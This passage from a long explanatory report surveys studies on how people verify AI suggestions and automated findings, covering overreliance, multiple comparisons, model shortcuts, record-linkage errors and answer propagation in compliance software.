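| Quotes, reasoning and verdicts | 86% | significantly below no assistance |

The search results and quotes significantly improved accuracy when the assistant was right (p = 0.009). When it was wrong, the small difference from the unaided group wasn't significant. When people also saw the assistant's reasoning and verdicts, they did best on the sentences it had judged correctly but worse than the unaided group on the others, as would be expected if they merely leaned towards its opinion. The losses cancelled most of the benefit, and their overall accuracy was not significantly better than without help.

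The evidence could have helped even when the verdict was wrong, because an assistant can find the right page and misread it, and a person who sees the page without the verdict may read it correctly. Search results without selected quotes made no difference in either case, and neither did a "debate", in which the assistant gave arguments for opposite verdicts. Jain and colleagues suggest that people may have ignored both.

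Of the nine kinds of help, only the quotes significantly raised overall accuracy (to 73.3%, p = 0.023), and with nine comparisons, one result that strong could arise by chance. A later run with 264 people gave a similar figure, 75.1%, but it had no unaided group for comparison, and some participants had done the task before.

In that later run, the researchers also let the assistant decide the sentences on which it was confident and used a majority vote of people who were shown quotes for the rest. This combination reached 91.3% accuracy on the full set, better than the assistant alone. The gain would be smaller with a single reviewer, because majority votes are more accurate than individual ones.

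The benefit also faded with practice. When the researchers later used the same pool of raters again, unaided accuracy on the full set had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Showing the quotes no longer made a significant difference on the difficult sentences, and showing everything, including the verdict and confidence, made people significantly less accurate. A records clerk who has settled pairs for years may therefore benefit less from a display than the newcomers it was tested on.

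Showing two possible answers makes the user choose between them. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, using difficult questions about topics such as science, long texts and deception. GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, gave its two most likely answers with a short explanation of each. On 122 questions where the model had low confidence, people's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the model's own 37.7%.

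Accuracy rose by 17.4 points when the model was right (p = 0.006), but the 5.3-point rise when it was wrong wasn't significant (p = 0.213). People tended to settle on the first suggestion and discount the second, even when the second was correct.

Xu and colleagues describe this as overreliance, but people improved slightly on the questions the model got wrong, rather than doing worse. Even the size of the difference is uncertain, because the model was wrong on about 76 of the 122 questions, so the smaller gain on those accounts for roughly a third of the total improvement. The experiment also can't separate the effect of the explanations from that of the answers, since nobody saw the two answers without the explanations. The researchers' reading of individual cases agrees with the argument about verification. They found that suggestions helped most when they gave people less to check, for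 example by narrowing a long text to one possibility, and that people used wrong suggestions as a shortcut on tedious questions.

### A case in which reviewers caught most mistakes

Court staff in Los Angeles have about four minutes to review a *default judgment*, a ruling in favour of the party that sued because the other side never responded. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) examines cases brought by companies that buy old debts. The files average about 55 pages, and a reviewer has to check, among other things, whether the documents prove the date of the last payment and whether the company sued within four years of it.

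The researchers built an assistant on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The model first extracts quotes and tables that bear on a legal requirement. A program then looks for them in the original file and discards any it can't find. The model writes its recommendation and explanation only after this check, with a link from each citation to the page. If the explanation gives 4 December 2022 as the date of the last payment, the reviewer sees the sentence from the complaint that contains this date. The model may still have misunderstood the sentence, but the sentence does appear in the file, and the reviewer can read it in seconds.

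Sixty-six law students received 80 minutes of training and had up to ten minutes to review each case. They completed 408 case reviews, half with the assistant and half without it. Students with the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate on the average requirement and took 25.9% less time. Accuracy on the last payment and time limit was 78% without the assistant and 88% with it, and accuracy on the amount of the debt was 86% without it and 95% with it.

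Students who had the assistant also caught most of its mistakes. On the cases it got wrong, they tended to do slightly worse than unassisted students, which suggests some overreliance. The benefits outweighed this because the assistant was right far more often than it was wrong.

For one requirement, students had to check that the company wasn't asking for more money than it had originally claimed. Assisted students caught 17 of the 18 faulty requests, compared with 11 for unassisted students. But they also rejected a few more of the valid requests, so average accuracy rose only from 90% to 91%.

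These results are encouraging, but no group saw the recommendation without the quotes, so some of the gain may have come from the recommendation alone. The website also marked any unanswered requirement as satisfied when time ran out, which would make slower reviewers appear to miss more defects. There were few defects to find. Only six cases had a gap in the chain of companies that had owned the debt, and each group found three of them.

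Several differences could explain the contrast with Irons and colleagues. The law students had an explanation, the words it relied on and the complete file, while the people in the other experiment had to judge an explanation without its source. The law students also had training and knew which requirement each quote had to meet. The two studies don't show which of these differences led to the better result.

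### Checking the numbers and missing the claim

Unlike the law students, who worked through a fixed list of requirements, the 22 participants in *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)* (Nguyen-Truong, Du and colleagues, 2026) chose how to check an article about the film industry against data on 1,724 films. A browser extension offered them an automatic check and a chatbot, both based on GPT-4.1, as well as the raw table and a charting tool.

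Most people used the AI for a first opinion and made the final decision themselves. On 55 occasions, someone drew a chart to test the automatic check's conclusion. Ten participants treated a chart that clearly supported or contradicted a claim as a reason to stop. Participants also commonly took agreement between several tools as a sign of success, but agreement between the chatbot and the automatic check is weak confirmation because both run on the same model and may make the same mistake.

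The researchers had planted six claims, and participants gave 79 verdicts on them:

| Researchers' own label | Verdicts | Automatic check agreed | Participants agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 45 | 44 | 42 |
| Misleading | 29 | 12 | 15 |
| Impossible to settle from the data | 5 | 0 | 3 |

On the misleading claims, people did only slightly better than the AI, although they had the data and the tools to examine it. Their average confidence across all their verdicts was 6.35 out of 7.

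Most of these errors came from one claim. Dramas had the highest average rating in the data, and the article concluded from this that audiences universally prefer serious storytelling. A chart of ratings by genre will confirm that rating, but it can't show that the conclusion follows from it, so checking the number carefully may make the conclusion look better supported.

The study was exploratory, with no comparison group, only one article, and participants who were mostly familiar with charts, so it can't show whether the tools changed people's accuracy. But it suggests that access to evidence isn't enough if people check a part of the claim that was never in doubt. It also shows that checking takes some people more effort than others. One participant found drawing charts too mentally demanding and used AI tools instead, despite trusting them less.

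### From answers to links

None of these experiments asked people to confirm links between records or software documents. Most asked them to judge answers and claims. The tasks are similar in that the user sees a proposal with some support and has to accept or reject it, but the evidence for a link can be of a different kind.

A link between a requirement and a test comes closest to being as easy to verify as a path through a maze, because the rationale can quote the lines of the test that, for example, enter five wrong passwords and check for a locked account. This works only if the team has already agreed on what it means for a test to "cover" a requirement. The quote is also more useful for confirming a link than for rejecting one. Fok and Weld point out that a drawn path that runs into a wall doesn't prove that the maze has no other path. Similarly, a badly chosen quote doesn't prove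 that the test never checks the lock, so the reviewer has to read the rest of the test to be sure.

The Keller files are harder. A note in the clinic's file that Maria Keller had moved from the hospital's postcode would nearly settle whether the two records match, but most records don't mention the other record. The clerk has to combine several inconclusive clues. Her task is closer to predicting incomes or reoffending, the tasks in Fok and Weld's review where lists of important factors didn't lead to complementary performance. A Splink chart of match weights is such a list, so by their argument it should help her less than the old addresses would, though none of these experiments tested such a chart.

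False links also tend to have misleading evidence. In the experiment with the animal articles, the text usually contradicted the wrong answers, so a reader could see from a passage about Scotland that the answer "Alberta" was wrong. But the files of two sisters may contain nothing that contradicts the claim that they are one person. If a program selects passages because they resemble each other, as with the two texts about a ring buffer in the NASA documents, it will show the reviewer the same resemblance that produced the false link. The advantage of evidence over explanations could therefore be smaller for links than the fact-checking results suggest, especially if the matcher chooses the evidence.

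Seeing the reason for one link may also not be enough to check it when a record has several plausible partners. Fok and Weld describe a maze with three exits, where the question is which exit is nearest. A path to one exit doesn't answer the question, but the shortest paths to all three would. Fok and Weld offer this as a conjecture they haven't tested. If they are right, that is a further reason to show a record's plausible partners together.

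The finding that persuasive reasons tend to raise acceptance is more likely to apply to links. It held when people judged the answers about animals and the sentences from Gemini, and bare labels had much the same effect on people comparing faces. These tasks have little in common except that people had to decide whether a system was right. The size of the effect for links is unknown, because it depends on the share of false links, how well the reviewers know the subject and how the system words its reasons. The models in the 2026 studies were also small or already dated when the results came out. A stronger model should propose fewer false links, but it may also give more convincing reasons for the false links it does propose.

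## Correlations found in data or learned by a model

If a clerk doubts that the two Keller files describe one woman, she can phone the clinic and ask about the 1994 operation. But if a program searches the hospital's database and reports that patients admitted on a Friday stay longer than others, she can't check this by opening one Friday patient's file. However long that patient stayed, the file neither confirms nor refutes the pattern, because the evidence for a correlation is the whole set of records. Even the whole set may not be enough, because the hospital wants to know whether the pattern will hold for next year's patients.

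The Friday pattern could be a coincidence that disappears in new data. It could also be real but have a different cause from the one people assume, for example if the hospital schedules its most complicated operations on Fridays. In either case it may be a *spurious correlation*, a pattern that appears in the available data but doesn't hold in the cases that matter, or holds for a different reason than people assume.

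### How many findings chance produces

A table with 100 variables contains 4,950 pairs. Suppose a program tests every pair and reports those that pass the usual 5% threshold, meaning that two unrelated variables would show a correlation that strong less than 5% of the time. If none of the variables were related, about 248 pairs would still pass. Statisticians call this the *multiple comparisons problem*.

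Real data usually contain some true relations as well. If 50 of the pairs are related and the test detects 80% of them, the program reports 40 true relations along with 245 of the 4,900 unrelated pairs. About 86% of its findings are false, although each passed a test at the 5% level. The threshold limits the share of unrelated pairs that pass, which is different from the share of reported pairs that are unrelated.

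Showing only the strongest correlations doesn't remove the problem. Among 4,950 unrelated pairs, the smallest p-value is typically around 1 in 5,000. That looks like very strong evidence to someone who sees a single chart and doesn't know how many pairs the program tried.

Statisticians have standard corrections for this. The *Bonferroni* correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, here 0.05 / 4,950, or about 0.00001. This keeps the chance of even one false finding below 5%, but it misses many weaker relations that are real. The *Benjamini–Hochberg* procedure limits the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of false findings among those reported. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest rank k for which

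p₍ₖ₎ ≤ (k / m) × q

and accepts the first k findings. Here m is the number of tests and q is the share of false findings the analyst will tolerate. With 4,950 tests and a q of 5%, a list of 40 findings is acceptable if the fortieth p-value is about 0.0004 or less.

Both corrections need the number of tests. A program that tests every pair can supply it, but a person browsing charts usually can't. *Investigating the Effect of the Multiple Comparisons Problem in Visual Analysis* (Zgraggen, Zhao and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with an invented charity worker who wants to know which thank-you gift brings donors back. He looks at ten years of data and sees that about half of the new donors give again in most years, but noticeably more do in 2016, when the gift was a USB stick. A test on the 2016 figures alone gives a p-value of 0.028, so he recommends the USB stick, which is the most expensive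 gift.

The figures were random. With ten comparisons at the 5% threshold, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. If 2016 was the only unusual year, its p-value needed to be 0.005 or less to pass the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure.

### What people report after looking at charts

Zgraggen and colleagues then tested how often people make this mistake. They gave 28 students up to 15 minutes to explore data about the customers of a fictional shopping site or the participants in a fictional sleep study, and asked them to write down "any reliable observations". All the students had taken at least introductory statistics. The researchers generated a separate dataset for each student and so knew which variables were related. Each shopping dataset had 12 variables and therefore 66 pairs, of which six were truly related.

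Over 60% of the students' observations were false, even counting their correct statements that two things were unrelated. When students claimed to have found a pattern, they were wrong 74% of the time on average. Only one observation in the study denied a relation that existed. Picking pairs of variables at random would have been wrong about 90% of the time, so the charts did help, though the comparison is rough because many observations were about averages or rankings.

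A false finding can also shape the rest of an analysis. One student wrongly concluded that people who fell asleep faster slept better, then spent the rest of her session looking for things that might affect how long it takes to fall asleep.

The researchers next ran statistical tests on the students' observations, using the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure with a 5% limit on the false discovery rate. On the data the students had explored, 11% of the patterns that passed were false on average. The students had picked these patterns because they stood out in that dataset, so the patterns were more likely to pass when tested on the same data. With a fresh dataset, the share of false patterns fell to roughly 5%.

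Correcting for all the comparisons students had made, including those they hadn't reported, brought the share of false findings down to about the same level as collecting new data did. The researchers watched each session's recording with the student, followed the student's eye movements, and asked what they had been comparing. They found 620 unreported comparisons, about 22 per person.

An ordinary charting tool can record which charts its users open, but it can't interview them, so it has to infer whether they are comparing two averages, two shapes or something else. In a preliminary trial, a simple program correctly identified the kind of comparison from the students' spoken remarks 68% of the time.

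The students had no reason to be cautious, and their charts didn't show how uncertain the averages were. So in *Odds and Insights*, Sarma, Pu and colleagues (2024) paid 180 people according to how well they decided. Each person saw 12, 16 or 20 charts at once, one per sales region. Each chart showed the profits of 20 of the region's 200 stores, and the person had to judge whether the region's stores made a profit on average.

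Correctly marking a region as profitable earned 50 points, and wrongly marking one lost 150. Leaving a region unmarked earned 10 points if it was unprofitable and lost 40 if it was profitable. With these rewards, marking a region gives a higher expected score than leaving it unmarked only if the chance that it is profitable is above 64%. The researchers designed the scheme to encourage a false discovery rate of no more than 25%.

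Testing every region separately without any correction would have had a false discovery rate of about 45%, and people who saw each store's profit as a dot did worse than that. The rate was 39% for people who saw the average with an interval around it, and 34% for people who saw a curve of likely averages. All three groups had the same incentives, so money alone didn't make people careful enough. People who saw the interval or the curve also missed more of the profitable regions.

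People didn't become stricter when they had more charts to judge. Their chance of wrongly marking a region was about the same with 12 charts as with 20, although statistical corrections become stricter as tests are added. Only two of the 180 people described making something like an adjustment in advance. Others became more careful after losing points, but an analyst at work may not learn that a finding was false for months, if ever.

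Background knowledge can keep people from being misled by some chance patterns. In *Trust Your Gut*, Koonchanok, Papka and Reda (2024) asked people how strongly they thought two things were related, such as time on social media and hours of sleep, then showed them a small sample of data and asked again. A statistical model updated its own estimate from the same sample using Bayes' rule, in one version starting from the person's prior belief. The model was more accurate overall, but people often did better when the sample was very misleading. They seemed to discount data that contradicted what they knew, though they were also overconfident in their answers.

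This result depends partly on how the researchers defined the truth. They set the "true" correlations by averaging the beliefs of 61 other people and generated data from those averages, so intuition should do well. The experiment supports using background knowledge where it is right, but can't show how often that is. A search for new correlations is most useful where common opinion is wrong or absent.

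### Findings that software proposes

Some products, such as the Quick Insights function in Microsoft's Power BI, automatically search a table for prominent patterns and show the user a set of charts. In *What are Data Insights to Professional Visualization Users?*, Law, Endert and Stasko (2020) interviewed 23 people who used charting software at work to learn what such charts lack compared with the findings that professionals value.

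Five of them stressed that they had to validate a finding before relying on it. One had helped a professor with a project whose results seemed to contradict a publication from MIT, and urged her to go back to the data source in case someone on the team had made a mistake. Another said mathematicians at his presentations wanted to know what he had excluded, whether he had filtered the data and which method he had used. He could answer because he had done the analysis himself. People who get a finding from an automated tool haven't done the analysis, and Law and colleagues think this makes the finding hard to trust. They recommend that tools show how they produced a finding and give users a way to verify it.

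Checking the source, the filters and the calculation would reveal a region counted twice. It wouldn't have helped the charity worker, because the 2016 figures were calculated correctly. To judge a finding like his, a user needs to know how many comparisons the software made before choosing this one, or how well the pattern holds in records left out of the search.

Seven interviewees also asked experts in the subject whether a finding meant anything. One analyst had seen customers' average bill suddenly fall, and then someone in a meeting mentioned a promotion in which the company was giving products away. The promotion is a fact from outside the chart, so the analyst can use it to test the explanation. If the promotion caused the fall, bills should have dropped only on the days and in the branches where it ran.

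Six interviewees described insights that confirmed something they already expected, and two thought such insights were more common than surprising ones. The confirmation adds little if people formed the expectation from an earlier chart of the same data.

### A million rules in an hour and a half

A program can produce more findings than an expert has time to judge. In *Expert-Driven Validation of Set-Based Data Mining Results*, Adomavicius (2002) describes a program that searched the shopping records of 1,903 American households for *association rules*, statements that purchases with certain features usually have another feature too. One rule was that a particular household mostly used coupons when it bought frozen yogurt in winter. The program found 1,022,812 rules, about 537 per household. At ten seconds per rule, one person would need 355 eight-hour days to judge them all.

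Adomavicius's method lets the expert give one answer for many rules at once:

- A redundancy check removes rules whose conclusion holds anyway. If a household's shopper is always a woman, a rule that its Monday shopper is a woman adds nothing.
- A filter accepts or rejects every rule that contains certain fields, such as all rules that don't mention a promotion.
- A grouping tool gathers rules with a similar structure. The expert can accept or reject the whole group, or open it and judge smaller groups inside it.

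The developers played the expert in the first two trials, and a marketing analyst did so in the third:

| | Promotions, developers | Seasons, developers | Seasons, analyst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 1.5 hours | 1 hour | 40 minutes |
| Rules rejected | 981,131 | 953,506 | 980,316 |
| Rules accepted | 26,878 | 40,650 | 42,496 |
| Undecided | 14,803 | 28,656 | 0 |

In the promotions trial, the redundancy check and four filters reduced the million rules to 37,777. The developers then grouped these, inspected the 50 largest groups, regrouped what was left and inspected another 50. They accepted 65 groups in all, containing 20,167 rules, so each click on "accept" approved 310 rules on average. The marketing analyst accepted every remaining rule once she saw nothing more to reject. Adomavicius thought she would have found more bad rules if she had continued.

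Like bulk acceptance of links, the method works well when one reason applies to the whole group. An analyst studying seasons can safely reject all rules that mention neither a season nor a day of the week, because none of them is relevant to her question. But she would have to check for coincidences rule by rule, because a group of similar rules could include a yogurt rule based on thirty purchases in one household and the same rule based on three in another. For each rule, she would need the number of purchases behind it or some later purchases to test it on.

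Rejecting a rule in these trials also didn't mean calling it false. The developers rejected as obvious a rule that a man usually bought the beer in one household, and accepted the yogurt rule because it was interesting. Adomavicius distinguishes whether a rule is statistically valid, whether an expert accepts it, and whether it brings any benefit in use. His expert judges the second, and he leaves detecting chance patterns largely to algorithms and statistical measures. The marketing analyst expected other experts to accept different rules. A company that later used these answers to teach a program which rules are true would therefore train it on the wrong labels.

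### Shortcuts inside a model

A predictive model also relies on correlations, but its output doesn't show them. Suppose a team trains a model to recognise horses, and many of its horse photos come from one photographer who puts a copyright mark in the corner. The model can learn to identify horses by the mark. A reviewer who checks its answers one by one will approve them all, because the photos do show horses. The fault appears only when someone uses the model on photos without the mark.

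An explanation can reveal such a shortcut even when the answer is right. If LIME or a similar method highlights the corner of the picture instead of the animal, the reviewer can see that something is wrong. This works only if the shortcut is a visible object in an odd place. If the photographer's camera had instead slightly blurred all the horse photos, the highlighting might follow the horse's outline and look reassuring.

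A team that suspects that the model relies on the copyright mark can compare the model's accuracy on many horse photos with and without the mark, or paint over the mark and see whether the answers change. Without a suspicion, the team doesn't know which photos to compare, so an explanation is most useful for suggesting what to test. An explanation that reveals no shortcut is weak evidence that the model has none, because attribution methods describe a model's behaviour only approximately.

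*Toward Harnessing User Feedback For Machine Learning* (Stumpf, Rajaram and colleagues, 2007) studied what people do when they see the reasons for a model's predictions. The study used 122 emails that an employee of the energy company Enron had sorted into four folders. Two programs predicted the folder for each email, one using rules and the other using a weight for each word. Thirteen students without a computer science background saw each prediction and its explanation on paper. They corrected any folder they thought was wrong, and wrote or said how the program should change.

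Some explanations exposed odd reasoning, which students could recognise more easily than a shortcut that looked sensible. One email counted as personal partly because of the word "ill", apparently the program's reading of "I'll". A student called the words "day", "soon" and "listed" "incredibly arbitrary". Another student praised a rule that put every email from Toni Graham in the folder for job applications. The rule made sense because her emails in the examples were about job postings and open positions, but it would misfile her first message about anything else.

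The students disagreed with the programs on 28% of the emails. In about four out of five of these cases, the student chose the folder that the Enron employee had used. After the students' corrections, accuracy was 71% to 72% with every kind of explanation. Before the corrections, accuracy on the full set of emails was 75% for the rules and 60% for the word weights, so the corrections may not have improved the rules.

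### Turning a correction into training

Stumpf and colleagues collected 331 criticisms and suggestions. More than half asked the program to use different words, and another 12% asked it to give a word more or less importance. The word-weight program can take in such advice fairly easily. It computes a score for each folder k,

score(k) = Σ wⱼₖ xⱼ

where xⱼ is 1 if feature j (a word or a sender) occurs in the email and 0 otherwise, and wⱼₖ is the weight of that feature for the folder. It then chooses the folder with the highest score. If a student says that Toni Graham's address shouldn't count, the developers can delete that feature from the training data. If she says that "bankruptcy" should count more, they can require a positive weight for it. But deleting the address leaves the weight of "Toni", from her signature, as it was, so the program may go on making much the same mistake.

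The researchers estimated that existing programs could use 27% of the suggestions without significant changes if they had general knowledge of English. Another 24% also required common sense, such as knowing which words belong to business talk. Many of the rest depended on facts about Enron or on links between messages. For example, one student wanted to file an email as company news because the chairman had sent it. The study shows that people can offer plenty of advice, but the researchers didn't retrain the programs with the suggestions, so it doesn't show whether the advice makes a model more accurate.

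The horse model has no weight for "copyright mark" that anyone could delete, so the correction has to work through the training. The team can add copies of the photos with the mark painted over or replaced by something random, and label them "horse" as before. The mark then no longer helps the model to tell horses from other pictures. Another way is to have the reviewer outline the part of the photo that shouldn't matter, and to add a penalty to the error that training minimises:

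total = prediction error + λ × Σ Aᵢ (∂f/∂xᵢ)²

Here Aᵢ is 1 for a pixel inside the outline and 0 elsewhere, ∂f/∂xᵢ measures how much the model's output changes when that pixel changes, and λ sets the penalty's weight. The model can reduce the total only by becoming less sensitive to the outlined area. Either correction removes only the shortcut the reviewer found, so if the same photographer always worked in one meadow, the model can rely on the grass instead.

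More accurate models may also make shortcuts harder to find. Stumpf and colleagues noticed that some students got through fewer emails when the rules were more accurate, and suggested that an accurate program with sensible explanations gives users few clues when it does make a mistake. This is a guess based on 13 people, but it fits the horse example, in which every answer the reviewer sees is correct.

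### When a correlation makes sense to an expert

Organisations that use such models for decisions about people often rely on staff to notice bad correlations. *Task 4*, guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), recommends that staff "sense-check" a model's correlations case by case, using their knowledge of the field and of the person concerned. The regulator points out that these models find correlations, not causes, and that no simple technical tool can pick out the ones that reasonably explain a result.

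In one of its examples, a model rejects a job candidate who spent several years caring for family full-time, because long unemployment is correlated with poor work performance in the model's data. The reviewer can see from the application why the candidate was out of work and decide that the correlation shouldn't count for much. In another example, a model predicts a high risk of lung cancer, partly from family history. The doctor knows that the patient doesn't smoke and that relatives share genes and surroundings, and concludes that family history is a strong factor in this case.

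Under the guidance, staff judge both whether a correlation is spurious and whether it applies to the person in front of them. A case file, such as the candidate's application, is good evidence of whether the correlation applies. But it contains almost nothing about whether unemployment and poor performance are related among thousands of other workers, or whether a hidden third factor explains both. The doctor is better able to judge whether a correlation with family history is spurious, because medical researchers have studied it in other patients. If the model had pointed to the patient's postcode, the doctor might have thought of air pollution and found that convincing too.

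Plausibility is weak evidence because people can find reasons for patterns that mean nothing. The charity worker can say that donors liked a useful gift. If fewer donors had come back in 2016, he could have said that an expensive gift made the charity look wasteful. Since he could explain either result, having an explanation can't help him tell a real effect from a random one.

Only 40 of the 285 correlations from the table of 100 variables were real. Suppose an expert can think of a good reason for 95% of the real ones and 70% of the coincidences (both figures are invented). She accepts 38 real correlations and about 172 coincidences, so 82% of the correlations she accepts are false, compared with 86% of the original list. In the terms of record linkage, "an expert finds it plausible" has a match weight of log₂(0.95 / 0.70), or 0.44 bits, while the matching birth date in the Keller files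 had a weight of 9.9 bits.

If she found reasons for only 10% of the coincidences, the false share would drop to 39%. Her judgement is worth more when she is harder to satisfy, and one way to make her so is to ask what she expects before she sees the result. If the figures are random, a charity worker who has to predict which gift will bring donors back, and roughly how many, will usually be wrong. Koonchanok and colleagues had found in earlier work that asking people what they expect before showing them a chart can reduce false discoveries.

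## What one confirmation sets in motion

If a clerk wrongly confirms the Keller link and the system only stores her answer, the hospital has one wrong link. But many systems also act on the answer. They may merge the two files, connect them to every file already linked to either one, and use her answer to train the matcher. Compliance software may copy a saved answer to questions the user hasn't opened. *Propagation* is this automatic spread of one confirmed answer or link to other records.

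### Three files and two clicks

Suppose a laboratory also has a Keller file:

| File | First name | Surname | Birth date | Postcode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (clinic) | Maria | Keller | 4 March 1961 | 22083 |
| B (hospital) | M. | Keller | 4 March 1961 | 20357 |
| C (laboratory) | Martin | Keller | 4 March 1961 | 20357 |

A clerk compares record A, for Maria, with record B, for "M.", and confirms the link because "M." could stand for Maria and a move could explain the different addresses. A week later, a colleague compares B with record C, for Martin. He confirms that link too, because the surname, birth date and postcode match and "M." could also stand for Martin. The system now treats Maria and Martin as one patient, although nobody has compared their records. They are probably twins, as anyone who compared A with C would suspect.

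This step is called *transitive closure*. If A and B are the same person, and so are B and C, then A and C must be too. *Case Count Metric for Comparative Analysis of Entity Resolution Results* (2026) explains that this makes two records equivalent even if they don't match each other. The logic is sound, but one of the two confirmed links here must be wrong, because M. Keller can't be both twins.

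The number of unreviewed links grows quickly with the size of the groups being joined. If B already belongs to a group of five files and C to a group of four, confirming the link between B and C creates 20 links, only one of which the reviewer has seen. Rejecting a link can also rule out others. If A and B are the same person but B and C are not, then A and C are not either, which *Adaptive Graph Refinement and Label Propagation with LLMs for Cost-Effective Entity Resolution* (2026) calls *negative transitivity*.

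Some programs use both rules to ask fewer questions, and then the order of the questions matters. Suppose files A, B and C all describe one person, and the reviewer would wrongly answer "different" for A and B but get the other two pairs right. If the program asks about A and B and then B and C, it infers that A and C are different, so two of the three pairs are wrong. If it asks about A and C and B and C first, it infers that A and B are the same and never asks the question she would have got wrong. *How Much Does One Wrong Answer Cost?* (2026) analyses this method mathematically. In its model, a "different" between two groups still applies after either group merges with another, so a wrong one can separate more and more records.

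The damage from chaining links together depends mainly on how accurate the individual links are. *Entity Resolution in Practice* (2026) reports two datasets on which joining every chain of matches lowered F1 from 0.540 to 0.000 and from 0.667 to 0.002, because common values connected unrelated records into enormous groups. In its tests, chaining was safe when the matcher's precision was above 0.9 and produced such groups when it was below 0.5. A program made these matches without a reviewer. But even if a reviewer rejected 80% of the false links and 5% of the true ones in a review band where half the links were correct, the remaining list would be only 83% correct, below the 0.9 precision above which chaining was safe.

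With a strict enough threshold, chains cause few false links. *Probabilistic linkage with graphs* (2026), whose data include the records of an HIV cohort, reports that precision was already high with transitive closure. But the strict threshold lowered recall by dropping true links with middling scores. A method that also used the links around each pair recovered many of those links.

A system can catch some errors by comparing the pairs that a chain implies. *TransClean* (2025) looks for false matches by checking whether the matcher's predictions agree with the matches they imply. In the Keller case, a low score for Maria and Martin would show that A–B or B–C was wrong, but not which one. *Entity Resolution in Practice* describes a "verified merge", which checks every pair of groups before joining three or more. That takes three checks for three groups and 45 for ten.

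### One answer for several laws

The two compliance platforms that Kekatos and colleagues describe, CYBERFORT and CYBER-BRIDGE, chain questions in a similar way. A user answers a question with yes, no, partial or not applicable, attaches a document as evidence, and saves. The software then takes three more steps on its own:

1. It collects every question linked to this one, either directly or through other questions.
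2. It writes the user's answer to all of them in the organisation's open assessments.
3. It copies the document to each of these answers as evidence.

A button labelled "AI Suggest" proposes further links between questions. Accepting one can enlarge a group of linked questions, so the next saved answer goes to more of them. The person who accepts it judges whether two questions belong together, but she may be joining two groups. If she links a group of ten questions to a group of six, the next answer saved for any of them fills in all 16.

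Kekatos and colleagues call this the *amplifier effect* and estimate how many compliance claims one answer produces:

A ≈ 1 + k(F − 1)

F is the number of frameworks (laws and standards) the organisation is working on, and k is the average number of links from a question to questions in other frameworks. With four frameworks and an average of three links per question, one answer produces ten claims. Kekatos and colleagues put k between 2 and 5 for question banks built around the Cyber Resilience Act, so with four frameworks one answer produces 7 to 16 claims.

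The paper describes the formula as an upper bound, because the real number depends on how densely the questions are linked. But if k counts only direct links, a long chain can exceed that bound. Ten questions linked in a row have an average of 1.8 links each, so with four frameworks the formula gives about six claims, but the software would copy the answer to all ten questions.

Their worked example extends the pair of questions about vulnerabilities to a chain of four:

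| Source | Question |
|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act | Does the cybersecurity risk assessment cover known vulnerabilities? |
| ISO/IEC 27001 | Is technical vulnerability management implemented? |
| NIS2, an EU directive on cybersecurity | Are vulnerability handling and disclosure measures in place? |
| Cyber Resilience Act, Annex I | Are products placed on the market without known exploitable vulnerabilities? |

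A user answers yes to the first question and attaches a report from OSV-Scanner, a program that searches software for known vulnerabilities. The platform then answers yes to the other three questions and attaches the same report to each. If the scan covered only one of the product's three components, all four answers are based on an incomplete scan. The platform logs each answer it changed separately, although a person made only one decision.

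The chain can also produce a false claim when the user's answer is correct, as it would for a firm that lists every known vulnerability but patches none. With patient files, a chain leads to a false conclusion only if one of its links is wrong. A chain of "related to" links can lead to one even if every link is right, because a reviewer could reasonably confirm that each question is related to the next and still end up with a group whose first and last questions need different answers.

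A line under each question, headed "COMMON IN", lists the assessments that will receive the answer. This gives the user some idea of where the answer will go, but she doesn't confirm each copy. CYBER-BRIDGE also has an AI assistant that finds similar questions and drafts answers to all of them. It shows the drafts together, and if the user accepts, the platform updates all of them at once.

### The proposed safeguards and measurements

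Kekatos and colleagues recommend requiring the user to approve a copied answer separately if it would change an existing answer, or if the question receiving it is mandatory and the original question isn't. This would protect answers that someone has already thought about. But if all four vulnerability questions were mandatory and still blank, neither condition would apply and the platform would fill them in as before. Requiring separate approval for every copied answer would prevent this, but users would have to click more.

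They also recommend a log of every AI action that affects an answer, a link or a piece of evidence. Each entry would record the user, the instructions given to the model and a digital fingerprint of its output. An auditor could then see which answers began as AI suggestions, which the current records may not show.

To find out how serious the effect is in practice, they propose five measurements:

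- **Distribution of answers.** A large share of yes answers to questions that no automatic monitoring can check would suggest optimism.
- **Time to answer.** A quick yes to a linked question would suggest that the user approved it without much thought.
- **Reuse of evidence.** A count of the answers attached to each document would show whether many claims depend on a few files.
- **AI assistance.** If people answer faster with AI help but give the same answers, the AI may only be saving time. If their answers also change, they may be relying on it too much.
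- **Favourable prompts.** The platform's language model would answer ten questions as a neutral consultant and again with instructions to favour the firm. Differences would show how easily users could steer it.

Kekatos and colleagues would measure the time to answer from when an answer is created to when it was last updated, so the figure needs careful interpretation. An answer that the software fills in by itself could show almost no time, while one that a user approves in two seconds and corrects a month later would show a month. Comparing answers with and without AI help has another weakness, because people may turn to the AI mainly for questions they find difficult.

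None of these measurements has results yet. Kekatos and colleagues assessed their own platforms and had access to the code, so their account of how answers spread is well supported. They ran no user study, and it is unknown how often the copied answers are wrong or whether users notice. They also rated eleven commercial tools from public documents, without trying them, and gave their own two platforms the lowest scores. They attribute the low scores to their deliberate choice to copy answers, which is meant to save small firms work. One of their planned experiments would test whether people answer differently when the screen shows how far an answer will spread.

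### Answers that change the matcher's next decisions

A reviewer's answer can also affect links that no chain connects to the one she reviewed. Li and colleagues describe several ways this happens in ontology-matching tools. AgreementMaker runs several matching algorithms and stores the scores they give each candidate link. When a reviewer accepts or rejects a link, the program raises or lowers the similarity value of other links with similar scores. If she wrongly rejects a link whose terms are spelled differently but have similar definitions, the program becomes less likely to keep other links of that kind.

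If a LogMap user wrongly accepts "muscle" and "muscle tissue" as equal, the program may discard the correct link between "muscle" and "muscle", because the two links share a term. Li and colleagues also cite an interactive procedure in which a link the user has confirmed cannot be removed later. If that link contradicts a correct one, the program may have to remove the correct one.

A reviewer's wrong answer can change which links a program asks about next. When a reviewer confirms a link, ALIN, another matching program, proposes links between related terms, so a reviewer who wrongly rejects the first link never sees those candidates.

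### A simulated reviewer who makes mistakes

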